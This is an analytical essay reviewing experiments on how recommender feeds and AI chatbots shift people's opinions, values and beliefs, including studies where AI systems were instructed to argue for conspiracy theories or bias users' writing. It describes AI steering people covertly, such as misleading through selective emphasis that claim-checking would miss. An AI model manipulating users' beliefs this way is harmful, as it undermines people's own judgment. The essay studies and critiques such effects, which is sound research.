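### What the user would have preferred by now

Forecasting starts from users as they are today, after years with the old recommender. If the old feed has already turned a documentary viewer into someone who watches clips, a forecast for a new feed that keeps them on clips will show no shift, because the shift happened before the forecast's starting point.

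In an appendix, Carroll and colleagues address the harder problem of estimating what a particular user would prefer now if a different policy had been running from the start. This is the first section's Y(0) for one individual, which by Holland's argument nobody can observe.

The method has two stages. First, a network estimates the user's initial preferences from the choices the user made later. A second network then predicts how preferences develop from that starting point under any given sequence of slates. It is trained to reproduce each user's real history from the estimated starting point. To get the counterfactual, the researchers run the second network from the beginning under the other policy.

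The records contain only the paths people took, so training never tests predictions about any other path. The simulation could rerun the same users under a random feed to check such predictions, and the estimates did somewhat worse there than on the other tasks. Errors in the estimated starting point carry over into later predictions, and the random feed differed from the policies behind the training data. The first network also recovers only the user's initial preferences, so the rest of their state of mind, such as what they expected the feed to offer, is lost.

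The penalty also depends on these estimates, because it compares each simulated user's preferences with those the same user would have developed on a random feed.

Unlike a randomised experiment, this method gives an estimate for an individual person, but it relies on a theory of how people's minds work to fill in whatever the records lack. Two users with identical records will get identical counterfactuals, even if one was about to develop an interest in opera and the other wasn't.

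### What a random feed leaves out

A random feed influences people because it reflects the mix of content in the catalogue. If 60% of what people upload is short clips, a random feed is 60% short clips, and a growing taste for them counts as natural. This problem didn't arise in the simulation because Carroll and colleagues spread the content evenly around the circle.

Their simulated users also had to pick something from every slate. The researchers say that adding a "none of these" option would fix this, but on a real platform it might change the baseline considerably. Many people given months of random videos would stop watching, and their preferences would then develop as they do when people spend their time on other things.

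Another objection is that some people want their tastes to change. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, call the reasoning behind natural shifts promising but the execution lacking. One of them dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, because he feels he is missing out. A recommender that gradually got him to enjoy mushrooms would score badly against both baselines, since he doesn't like them at the start and wouldn't after a random feed. They also describe the reverse case, a guilty pleasure, such as a film someone enjoys but wishes they didn't. A recommender that preserved that taste would score well.

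Ashton and Franklin conclude that causal analysis alone is not enough and that recommenders must also learn which changes people would welcome. They suggest asking people for consent beforehand, much as film ratings warn viewers about a film's content. They admit that a recommender could get around this safeguard by changing people's meta-preferences first.

This objection is stronger against the penalty than against the measurement. Knowing that a recommender will make someone like mushrooms is useful whether or not they want to like them, and a designer could estimate the shift first and then ask the person about it. The penalty discourages shifts away from the baseline even when users want them, and Carroll and colleagues accept that it will sometimes penalise harmless policies. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) later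 replaced the random feed with a policy of doing nothing, and acknowledges that tying an AI to a person's natural path means giving up on helping them do better.

### Real records, and what they lack

There appears to be no published application of the method to real users, although it needs only slates and choices, which every large platform records. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) describes it as a proposal, and Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, still list learning how preferences change as an open technical problem.

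*KuaiRand* (2022) is a dataset from Kuaishou, a Chinese video app with more than 300 million daily users. For two weeks, the app inserted randomly chosen videos into people's normal feeds without telling them and recorded responses such as clicks and watch time. These responses are good evidence of what people like at a given moment, because the recommender didn't choose the videos to suit them. They would be useful for checking an assumed choice model. But the recommender still chose the rest of the feed, so the data don't show how two weeks of only random videos would affect people's tastes.

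*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023) comes closer to comparing policies. Automated accounts first watched the same sequence of videos, taken from a real person's history, so that YouTube's system treated them as the same viewer. Then some of them stopped following the person's choices, and the researchers compared how partisan the watched and recommended videos were. The difference measures how much the recommender contributes to what a person sees. Bots have no preferences to shift, so the study can't show how the videos affect the person watching.

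Rystrøm (2023), in *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*, looked for changes in real people by analysing Amazon book ratings from 1998 to 2018. He used a measure called Barrier-to-Exit, meant to indicate how much effort it takes to show the system that one's tastes have changed. For users whose ratings in a category went from unusually high to unusually low, it is the sum of the middling ratings they gave in between. Of about 15 million users, 50,626 showed this change, and their barrier rose significantly over the twenty years. He had no record of what Amazon had recommended to them and no comparison group without recommendations, so changes in the catalogue or in how people review books could have produced the same trend. He acknowledges these problems, and that the measure may not capture difficulty in changing one's preferences at all.

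Simulations now start from more realistic data. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) bases its users on real records of Amazon purchases and of listening on the music service Last.fm (1,021 shoppers and 366 listeners after filtering), but a model simulates their later choices.

To test the network properly on real people, a platform would publish its forecast for a new policy, assign some users at random to that policy and others to a random feed, and compare what both groups chose with what the network had predicted. This is feasible because platforms and researchers already run live experiments that change people's feeds. The test would show whether the network predicts behaviour correctly, but estimates of the preferences behind that behaviour would still depend on the choice model unless the platform also asked people what they liked.

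## Live experiments that switch a recommendation feed on or off

In 2023, X (formerly Twitter) offered two feeds. The "Following" tab showed posts from the accounts a person followed, newest first. The "For you" tab, which was the default, used an algorithm to add posts from other accounts, move some posts up and hide others. Anyone could switch tabs, so researchers could run an experiment without X's help by paying people to stay on one of them.

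In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) switched the algorithm on or off for 4,965 active users in the United States. People whose algorithm was off still used X, but through the Following tab, where they saw posts from every account they had chosen to follow.

### Two experiments in one

The survey company YouGov recruited the participants in July 2023 and asked which feed they already used. About 76% were on the algorithmic feed and 24% on the chronological one. Each person was then randomly assigned to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks, regardless of which they had been using.

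This produced two separate experiments, each with its own control group of people who kept the feed they already had. Of the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed, 580 switched the algorithm on. Of the 3,759 who started on the algorithmic feed, 1,841 switched it off.

At the end, the researchers asked participants which policy areas mattered most and what they thought of the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. These are some of the results:

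| | Stayed chronological | Switched on | Stayed algorithmic | Switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Considers the Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Follows a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Switching the algorithm on moved people in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21) on an index combining all the questions about policy and current news. A shift of that size would move the median person to about the 55th percentile. Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect. The estimate was 0.02, with a margin of error of roughly 0.04 either way, so a reversal of 0.12 would have been easy to detect.

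Neither switching the feed on nor switching it off changed which party people identified with or their affective polarisation (how much more warmly they feel towards their own party than towards the other). The opinions that did change are attitudes rather than values. Ranking policy areas comes closest to measuring general priorities, but someone who has just read seven weeks of posts about crime may rank crime higher without caring about anything new.

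Republicans and Independents seem to account for the average shift, while Democrats' views hardly changed. Gauthier and colleagues warn that their sample is too small to test differences between groups reliably.

The questions about Trump, Ukraine and policy priorities appeared only in the final survey. We therefore don't know whether people who switched the algorithm on became more conservative over the summer, or didn't change while the control group became more liberal. The induced shift is the same in both cases, because it depends only on the two groups' final answers.

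About 85% of participants said they stuck to their assigned feed always or most of the time, and the results were very similar when the researchers allowed for the rest. About 18% of those who completed the first survey never completed the last one, and people who had to switch feeds were slightly more likely to drop out. The researchers calculated how far this dropout could have distorted the results and concluded that it didn't explain them.

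### Why switching off didn't undo the shift

This seems to be partly because the algorithm changed whom people followed. Some participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. Posts from news organisations made up 26.7% of the chronological feed but only 11.3% of the algorithmic one. The algorithmic feed had a larger share of posts from political activists (27.3%, compared with 21.5%) and of conservative posts (17.1%, compared with 14.6%), but only a slightly larger share of liberal posts (33.0%, compared with 32.0%).

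People who switched the algorithm on then began following some of the accounts it showed them, especially conservative activists, whose posts also appear in the Following tab. By the end of the experiment, the share of posts from conservative accounts in the chronological feed was 9 percentage points higher for people who had switched the algorithm on than for people who had never switched. Only 599 participants recorded their feeds at the end, so this estimate is imprecise (the interval runs from 2.6 to 15.5 points). But this difference means that going back to the Following tab would not have restored these people's old feeds.

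It helps to write a person's opinion as Y(earlier feed, current feed). The switch-off experiment estimates

Y(on, off) − Y(on, on),

which is close to zero. The switch-on experiment estimates

Y(off, on) − Y(off, off),

which is 0.12. Anyone who treats removing the algorithm as a return to the baseline is assuming that Y(on, off) equals Y(off, off), and neither experiment tests that. To test it, one would have to assign people's earlier feeds at random too.

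The table suggests the assumption is wrong. Anti-Zelensky sentiment was 40.2% among people who had switched the algorithm off, close to the 41.0% among those who kept it on and well above the 33.4% among those who stayed on the chronological feed. However, people had chosen their original feeds, and those on the chronological feed were slightly older, more educated and more likely to use X for hard news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the two groups to match on such characteristics and still found the asymmetry, but they acknowledge that a trait they didn't measure, such as a desire for control, could affect both which feed people choose and how they react to a new one.

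Another, simpler explanation may be that people keep an opinion once they have formed it, whoever they follow afterwards. No participant had the algorithm switched on and then off again during the experiment, so the data can't separate this from the effect of the newly followed accounts. A longer experiment could separate the two by switching chronological users to the algorithmic feed for seven weeks, then switching a random half of them back and removing the newly followed accounts for some of that half.

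Most of the Dallas voters' shifts had disappeared ten months later, after they had returned to their usual friends and news sources. By contrast, an X user who turns off the algorithm still follows accounts that the algorithm helped to choose.

Many of the people who stayed on the chronological feed had probably used the algorithmic feed before, since Twitter introduced it in 2016 and by 2023 people had to opt out of it. They therefore can't serve as a baseline of people never exposed to the algorithm. The effect of never having had it could be larger than 0.12, or different in kind.

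Simulations can build in the same assumption without making it obvious. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) models a chronological feed in which users see only the influential accounts they have already retweeted. Turning off the algorithm lowers engagement and spreads it more evenly over those accounts. The accounts stay fixed, so the model shows what happens when the algorithm stops selecting posts but its earlier effects on users' connections remain.

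### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Before the X experiment, the best-known evidence pointed to no political effect. During the 2020 US election, Andrew Guess and colleagues worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to replace some users' normal feeds with chronological ones. "Off" again meant that people kept using the platform but saw the newest posts first. The Facebook experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December.

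The academics had unusual independence for a study that depended on Meta. *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, a statement from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics, says Meta could reject a design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons and could not censor the findings. According to Tech Policy Press's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, one hypothesis was that a chronological feed would reduce polarisation on political issues.

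People given the chronological feed saw a different amount of political content and used the platforms less, but as far as the researchers could detect, their political attitudes and polarisation stayed about the same. Some readers concluded that algorithms have little to do with polarisation.

The X result gives a reason to doubt that conclusion, because the 2020 experiment only switched the algorithm off. We would expect the result Guess and colleagues found if Facebook's algorithm had never had any effect, but also if it had already influenced people's views or their choice of pages to follow. We would need a switch-on experiment on Facebook to tell these apart, and X's result can't replace one because the two platforms have different content and owners.

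### A control group that changed during the experiment

Another problem with the Facebook experiment is that Meta altered the normal algorithm, which the control group used, while the study was running. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta introduced 63 emergency "break-glass" changes around the election, some meant to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible. Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes.

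This matters most for the finding that the algorithm protected people from misinformation. Guess and colleagues reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues tracked views of news articles in a separate Meta dataset over the year around the experiment. They found that untrustworthy outlets' share of views fell by about 24% after the election, probably because of the emergency changes.

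If untrustworthy posts made up 10% of the chronological feed, they would have made up about 5.9% of the algorithmic feed. If the emergency changes had cut that figure by 24%, its usual level would have been 5.9 ÷ 0.76, or about 7.8%. The ordinary algorithm would still have shown a smaller share of untrustworthy posts than the chronological feed, but by 22% rather than 41%.

This correction is only a rough guide. The emergency period covered about 50 of the experiment's 91 days, which makes the correction too large. A surge in election misinformation may also have hidden part of the drop, which would make the correction too small. The two teams also defined "untrustworthy" differently. Guess and colleagues counted posts by users with two or more reports against them, while Bagchi and colleagues counted links to outlets that a rating organisation had marked down for factual reporting.

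Guess and colleagues acknowledged in their original paper that a different ranking system might have produced different results. Bagchi and colleagues reply that this caveat doesn't cover a control condition that changed partway through. Because of that change, the experiment compared a chronological feed with an average of two or more algorithms, one of which Meta had designed for an emergency.

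The criticism applies less directly to political attitudes. Bagchi and colleagues have no data on those and suggest only that other results might also differ if someone repeated the study. An unusually cautious algorithm would plausibly influence people's politics less, which would make it harder to detect a benefit from switching it off.

Platforms don't register changes to their algorithms the way researchers can register their plans before an experiment. A company that knew it was being studied could temporarily improve its algorithm. This is less of a concern in the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues because X wasn't involved, but X could still have changed its feed during the seven weeks without telling anyone. Working without X also meant that the researchers had a smaller sample and had to rely on most participants' own reports of which feed they used.

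### Leaving the platform altogether

Hunt Allcott and colleagues tested a much stronger intervention by having people deactivate Facebook, so that participants saw neither the algorithm's selections nor posts from the accounts they followed. Gauthier and colleagues report that deactivation in 2018 reduced political polarisation. In a second experiment, during the 2020 election, deactivation lowered self-reported net votes for Trump, but the effect fell short of the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

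Gauthier and colleagues suggest that their explanation also fits these results, because deactivation cuts people off from accounts that the algorithm led them to follow, while a chronological feed doesn't. That is reasonable, but deactivation also removes friends' posts and arguments in the comments, and people spend the freed time on something else. The comparison therefore measures the effect of Facebook as a whole against whatever replaces it, and can't show how much of that effect comes from the recommender. Deactivation also doesn't return people to how they would have been without Facebook, since they keep any opinions they formed there.

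### Changing one kind of post

Researchers can also leave the algorithm on and edit its output. They usually do this with a browser extension, because platforms rarely agree to experiments, as NYU CSMaP's *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025) notes.

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) reports an experiment on X users whose For you feeds contained at least 5% political or social content. For ten days, an extension moved posts expressing hostility towards the other party or anti-democratic attitudes up or down the feed. A total of 727 people completed the part of the experiment that reduced exposure to these posts, and 529 completed the part that increased it. Few participants understood what had changed, so they are unlikely to have adjusted their answers to please the researchers.

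Re-ranking did alter affective polarisation, which neither switch in the seven-week X experiment had changed. The two findings are compatible because swapping one whole feed for another changes many things at once, including the amount of news, entertainment and activism, and some of these changes could offset each other. The re-ranking experiment isolates the effect of one type of post. Its baseline is the feed that X's algorithm would otherwise have shown, so it measures the effect of adjusting the algorithm and does not measure the effect of having none.

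A short experiment may also pick up changes in behaviour before any change in opinion. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024) describes a study that made people's browsers show the algorithmic timeline for one week and the chronological timeline for another. The researchers found that people's behaviour changed, but their perceptions of the platform and its news changed little. When people use both timelines in turn, the first week may also affect the second, which is the problem Holland identified with testing the same person twice. On X, the accounts people follow are one obvious way this could happen.

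All of these experiments change the feeds of a few people while everyone else's stay the same. Someone on a chronological feed still sees posts that the people they follow found through the algorithm and shared. Switching off the algorithm for everyone could therefore have a different effect from switching it off for one person, and experiments that randomise individuals can't measure that difference. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues that randomised trials suit outcomes that are independent from person to person, and are poorly suited to outcomes such as the polarisation of a whole society.

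### Bots that follow a real person's history

YouTube offers no simple switch like X's, so Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues instead asked what a person would have watched by following only the recommender (*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*).

The researchers took viewing histories from a panel of Americans who had let a research company record their desktop browsing. For each of 125 histories, mostly from people who watched far-right videos, four bots first watched the same 60 videos from that history. One bot then continued with the next 60 videos the real person had watched. Another always played the top video in the "up next" sidebar. The other two picked at random, one from the sidebar and one from the homepage.

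The bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the bot that copied the person. The gap was small for people with centrist histories and grew with the amount of far-right content in a person's history. Subscribing the bots to the person's three most visited channels made little difference. The researchers conclude that since YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019, recommendations have, if anything, moderated what people watch.

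The method defines a user's preference as the partisanship of the person's path minus that of the recommender's path. If the person's videos average 0.15 on a scale of partisanship and the "up next" videos average 0.09, the preference is 0.06. But the 0.15 comes from someone who was using YouTube with recommendations on the screen, perhaps for years. If earlier recommendations had given that person a taste for partisan videos, the method would count that taste as the person's own preference.

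The experiment has no "off" condition. One bot copies a person's past choices without using the recommendations it is shown, but that person may have followed recommendations when making those choices. The comparison shows that someone with this history would see less partisan videos if they followed only YouTube's recommendations, but not what they would have watched if YouTube had never recommended anything.

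The researchers also measured how quickly YouTube responds when a viewer's taste changes. Bots watched 30 far-right videos and then switched to videos from a centrist viewer's history. After about 30 of these, the sidebar showed almost no far-right videos, but the homepage still showed a few after 90. When bots had watched 120 far-right videos first, the sidebar adjusted just as fast and the homepage more slowly. The bots completed months of viewing in two or three days, and YouTube's system might respond differently to someone watching at a normal pace.

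## Experiments in which the AI was told to take a side

Researchers who build their own chatbot or writing assistant can choose its instructions, unlike those who study a platform's feed. Several teams have told an AI to argue for one side of a question and measured how far its users moved towards that side. The results show how far an AI can move people when it is told to, which may be further than an assistant without an assigned side would.

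### Writing with a biased assistant

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had an autocomplete assistant whose suggestions supported the view that it is good, some had one whose suggestions supported the view that it is bad, and a control group wrote without AI. Waldron (2023) reports in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* that people with a biased assistant were twice as likely as the control group to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant's view, and significantly more likely to say afterwards that they held it.

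*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, *Science Advances*, March 2026) reports two further experiments with 2,582 people. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the set-up. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in schools. One group wrote without AI. Another had an assistant based on GPT-3.5 that suggested phrases of about 24 words in favour of testing, which writers could accept with the tab key. A third group had no assistant but read a fixed list of the AI's arguments before writing.

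Everyone then answered a survey that hid the question about testing among unrelated ones. People who had used the assistant were almost half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than people who had written without AI (about 12 points on a scale from 0 to 100). The fixed list had a weaker effect, so the shift wasn't only due to new arguments.

About 30% of the people with the assistant accepted none of its suggested phrases, and their opinions shifted too. They weren't a random subset, because they chose to reject the suggestions. But people who reject arguments for testing probably like testing less than average, which would make a shift look smaller, so this selection is unlikely to explain the finding. The finding also complicates the researchers' explanation that the assistant works partly by getting biased views into people's own writing, although these people may have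 put the suggested arguments into their own words.

In the second experiment, 1,097 participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of felonies, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant now used GPT-4 and leaned conservative or liberal depending on the topic. This time the researchers had measured everyone's opinions weeks earlier. People who wrote without AI didn't shift on average, while those who wrote with the assistant moved towards its side.

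### How close writing alone comes to reflection

Writing an essay without AI comes closer to unassisted reflection than the other control conditions described so far. Both groups think about the same question and have to put their reasons into words, so explaining oneself doesn't account for a difference between them.

Writing a short essay without the assistant is still a limited form of reflection. It takes minutes, and someone who has to explain their stance may defend the view they already hold instead of questioning it. The assistant may also have let people finish sooner, so the two groups may not have thought for the same length of time. Outside an experiment, a person who is unsure about fracking can look things up or ask a friend. A control group given an afternoon and a library might have changed their views a lot, possibly towards the assistant's position.

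Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments can't identify the psychological mechanism. People may adjust their opinions to match what they have written, infer their opinions from it, or just have its arguments fresh in mind. All of these could also happen to someone writing alone, but that person's own first thoughts would determine which way their opinion shifted.

### Warnings and corrections

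Roughly three-quarters of the people who had the assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. In the second experiment, the researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards, but neither reduced the shift.

Warnings can work in other circumstances. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to persuade 2,144 Americans to accept the consensus among economists on a policy question. It was less persuasive to participants who had first read that its training data favoured sources aligned with the opposing party. That warning gave people a reason to think the AI was biased against them personally, whereas a general notice of bias leaves them to work out which sentences to distrust.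 The formats also differed, and an open argument may be easier to resist than a phrase that completes one's own sentence.

With either kind of warning, researchers still can't tell where people would have ended up without the AI. A person who knows that the AI was biased may correct too little or too much, and has no way to check whether they did.

### A chatbot that pushed towards the middle

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) makes the stronger claim that five-minute conversations changed people's moral values and that the effect grew over two weeks. The 53 participants, mostly students in their early twenties at the University of Hong Kong, rated eight mildly immoral acts, such as a manager promoting his relative despite her poor performance, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After each rating,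 the participant talked with a chatbot for five minutes and rated the same act again. For four of the acts, the chatbot discussed the act and tried to change the rating. For the other four, it chatted about something harmless, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. Two weeks later, 47 participants rated all eight acts once more.

The chatbot tried to lower the rating if someone had first rated an act above 5, and to raise it if they had rated it below 5. If the first rating was exactly 5, the chatbot chose a direction at random.

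This rule makes the results hard to interpret, because ratings above and below the middle tend to move that way by themselves. Someone who rates an act 8 may think it is an 8, or may think it is a 7 and be in a severe mood. The mood will probably have passed by the next time, so ratings that researchers pick out for being high tend to fall, and those they pick out for being low tend to rise. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. If *m* is the average rating and *r* is the correlation between ratings on two occasions, the expected second rating is

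m + r × (first rating − m).

In the online experiment with sacrificial dilemmas described earlier, judgments about a week apart had a correlation of 0.66. Suppose the same holds here, and take *m* as 5.40, the average starting rating of the control acts. The table compares the resulting forecast with the results for the 26 people who had at least one act in every condition:

| Acts | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later | Two-week forecast with no chatbot effect |
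|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot pushed down | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 | 6.78 |
| Chatbot pushed up | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 | 3.94 |
| Control | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 | 5.40 |

The ratings that the chatbot pushed down fell by 0.52 over two weeks, while regression to the mean alone would have lowered them by 0.71. The ratings it pushed up rose by 1.48, about twice the 0.75 expected from regression. If *m* is 6.06, the average starting rating of everyone who returned, the forecast ratings are 7.00 and 4.17, and the conclusion is much the same. So the chatbot may not have caused any of the lasting move towards leniency, but it may have caused some of the move towards strictness. The forecast is rough because nobody knows the true correlation for these acts.

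The control acts don't rule this out, even though their average hardly moved, because that average combined high and low ratings. If half the control ratings had started at 7.5 and half at 3.3, regression to the mean would have moved them to about 6.8 and 4.0, and the average would have stayed at 5.4.

Teng and colleagues' overall measure of persuasion has the same weakness. It expresses each change as a fraction of the first rating. For acts the chatbot discussed, it counts movement in the chatbot's direction as positive. For control acts, it counts rises as positive and falls as negative. Suppose the chatbot has no effect, and ratings of 7.5 and 3.3 drift to 6.8 and 4.0. If the chatbot had discussed the acts, the changes would count as 0.09 and 0.21, averaging 0.15. For control acts, they would count as −0.09 and 0.21, averaging 0.06. Teng and colleagues report averages after two weeks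 of 0.158 for discussed acts and 0.030 for control acts. The close match is partly luck, since the real ratings weren't split evenly, but a chatbot with no effect could produce a gap of this kind.

### The reply on regression

Teng and colleagues address the problem in their supplement by dividing the control acts into those first rated above 5 and those first rated below. This is the right comparison, and it supports an immediate effect. Five minutes after the first rating, ratings of the acts the chatbot had discussed had shifted, while ratings of the matching control acts had not. The evidence is modest for the downward push (p = 0.045) and better for the upward one (p = 0.008). Regression to the mean should be weak over five minutes anyway, because people remember the rating they just gave.

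For the two-week claim, the supplement compares the ratings straight after the conversation with those at follow-up. Ratings of control acts that had started above 5 fell significantly during that time (p = 0.005), while the ratings that the chatbot had already lowered stayed where they were. Teng and colleagues read this as a sign that persuasion lasted, but the fall in the control ratings means that the difference the chatbot had made was shrinking. Testing whether any of it remained would require comparing the change from the first rating to the last between the two sets of acts. The data exist, but neither the paper nor its supplement reports this comparison.

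Even the immediate effect may not have come from the chatbot's arguments. The chatbot was instructed to have people restate the event and explain their rating, and then to raise considerations such as the person's motives or the harm done. People in the control rounds talked about pets. Nobody spent five minutes thinking about the act without a chatbot, or discussing it with one that hadn't been told to take a side, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the chatbot's arguments from the effect of thinking about the act again.

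The effect sizes are also wrong. For the immediate difference in the persuasion measure, the paper gives t(50) = 3.514 and d = 0.181. In a paired test, *d* is *t* divided by the square root of the number of people, which here is 3.514 ÷ √51, or about 0.49. Most of the other values labelled *d* appear to be the standard deviation of people's changes, since treating them that way reproduces the reported p-values. The mean change should have been divided by this standard deviation to give *d*. On that reading, the correct *d* for the acts pushed down is 0.394 ÷ 0.735 = 0.54 straight after the conversation and 0.526 ÷ 1.038 = 0.51 two weeks later. For the acts pushed up, *d* falls from 0.79 to 0.65. The claim that the effect strengthened therefore rests on a growing spread in people's changes, which is to be expected as time passes.

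The ratings also measure people's judgments about eight cases rather than their values. If people's standards had changed, their ratings of how much the wrongdoers deserved punishment should have changed too, but the effects on those ratings were weak and inconsistent.

### Advice with and without reasons

Teng and colleagues could have avoided most of the trouble with regression by choosing the chatbot's direction at random for every act. When participants rated an act 8, the chatbot would then have argued for leniency in half the cases and for severity in the other half. Regression would have affected both halves equally, so any difference between them would have come from the chatbot.

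Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, assigned the direction at random in this way. Their participants had to judge whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that will otherwise kill five people. Before answering, they read a short exchange in which an adviser recommended either sacrificing one life to save five or not doing so. The advice came with an argument or without one, and the researchers attributed it either to ChatGPT or to an unnamed "moral advisor". That makes eight groups, with 1,269 people in total. These are the shares who thought it right to push the stranger:

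| Adviser | Argument given | Advised to sacrifice one | Advised against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% |
| Moral advisor | Yes | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor | No | 78% | 19% |

Advice from ChatGPT made a difference of 43 percentage points with an argument and 54 without one, but the gap between the two was not significant. Unexplained advice gave people no argument to learn from, so following it looks more like deference than reflection. Krügel and colleagues suggest that a dilemma is uncomfortable and that any advice offers a way out. They point to signs that people justified their choice afterwards. Those who followed the advice rated it as more plausible when they thought it came from ChatGPT, although the wording was the same.

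The gaps may be somewhat too large, because the analysis includes only people who could correctly recall who had advised them and what the advice was. People who disagreed with the advice may have been less likely to remember it. No participants judged the dilemma without advice. Other research has found that most people think it wrong to push the stranger, which suggests that the gaps came mostly from the advice to push, but that research involved different people answering under different conditions.

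### What the gap between two arms measures

In an opposed-direction design, researchers randomly assign people to an AI that argues for a view or one that argues against it, then compare the two groups' final views. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) used this design in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, which reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who gave ratings between 25 and 75. An AI then argued for or against the theory, and the participant rated it again.

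The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o from which the researchers had removed nearly all safeguards. Belief in the theory started at about 55. It rose by 13.6 points among people whose AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 among those whose AI argued against it, so the groups ended 25.7 points apart.

Write Y(for) and Y(against) for where a person would end up after each conversation, and keep Y(0) for the outcome without AI. Then

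Y(for) − Y(against) = [Y(for) − Y(0)] + [Y(0) − Y(against)].

Y(0) cancels out because it appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the experimenter can measure the gap without knowing the un-steered path. Regression to the mean and the effect of thinking about the subject also cancel out.

For the same reason, the gap contains no information about Y(0). Here are three possible answers to the question of where participants would have ended up if they had thought about their theory alone:

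| Belief after reflecting alone | Effect of arguing for | Effect of arguing against | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | +23.6 | −2.1 | 25.7 |
| 55 | +13.6 | −12.1 | 25.7 |
| 65 | +3.6 | −22.1 | 25.7 |

If people who examine a conspiracy theory on their own tend to notice its flaws, the top row is nearest the truth. In that case, the AI arguing against the theory did little more than speed up a change that would have happened anyway, while the AI arguing for it moved people far from where they would have ended up on their own. If people on their own tend to talk themselves into such theories, the bottom row is nearer. The experiment can't distinguish these cases.

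Costello and colleagues left out a neutral group because, in earlier work with this method, people who talked with an AI about an unrelated topic hardly changed their beliefs. That finding supports the middle row only if an unrelated conversation is the right baseline. It is the same kind of baseline as the conversations about cats and dogs, and it gave people no reason to reflect on their conspiracy theory.

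The gap can also miss steering altogether if both versions of the AI push beliefs in the same direction. This nearly happened in the fourth experiment, which used four commercial models with their normal safeguards. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 mostly followed instructions and raised belief by 16 to 23 points when told to argue for the theory. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory whatever its instructions, and belief fell by 14.0 points in the group where it was told to promote the theory. If belief in its other group had fallen by 18 points, the gap would have been only 4 points, even though both groups' beliefs had changed a lot. Someone worried about steering would want to detect an AI that leans the same way with all its users, however they prompt it, and an opposed-direction design is poorly suited to detecting this.

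Jakesch and colleagues avoided both problems in their 2023 study of biased writing assistants. They had an assistant for each side and a group that wrote alone, so one can compare the two assisted groups with each other and with the baseline.

### Steering with accurate claims

In their third experiment, Costello and colleagues told an ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. When it argued against the theories, it lowered belief by 11.0 points, about as much as before. When it argued for them, it raised belief by only 4.6 points, compared with 11.9 for the same model without the restriction. Part of this difference came from conversations in which the model ended up arguing against the theory instead.

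Participants' beliefs still moved somewhat towards theories that were overwhelmingly false. Across the first three experiments, belief rose even in the quarter of conversations in which the AI's claims were most accurate. The AI could mislead by emphasising suggestive facts and leaving out context, so checking the accuracy of each statement wouldn't reveal the steering.

In the first experiment, 26.5% of the checkable claims for the theories were false, compared with 11.8% of those against them. Participants still rated the two AIs as about equally unbiased, and thought the one promoting the theories had the better arguments.

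After the final measurements, the researchers told participants in the group with the promoting AI that it might have misled them, and a second AI conversation rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. Telling people about the writing assistant's bias had changed nothing, so addressing specific claims seems to matter. But the correction was also a conversation with an AI that took a side, and it didn't simply undo the first AI's influence.

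The measured shift also depends on what researchers ask people to do. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation. After an AI argued against the theory, the share who would post in its favour fell by 23.9 percentage points. After an AI argued for it, that share rose by less than 9 points with each of the three models that followed instructions, an increase too small to distinguish reliably from chance. Private belief, however, moved by similar amounts in both directions. A researcher who looked only at the posts would have concluded that the AI could turn people against the theory but not towards it.

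These are beliefs about facts, such as whether the government staged an event. They are less closely related to values than attitudes are, and people may give them up more easily than their views about what matters in life.

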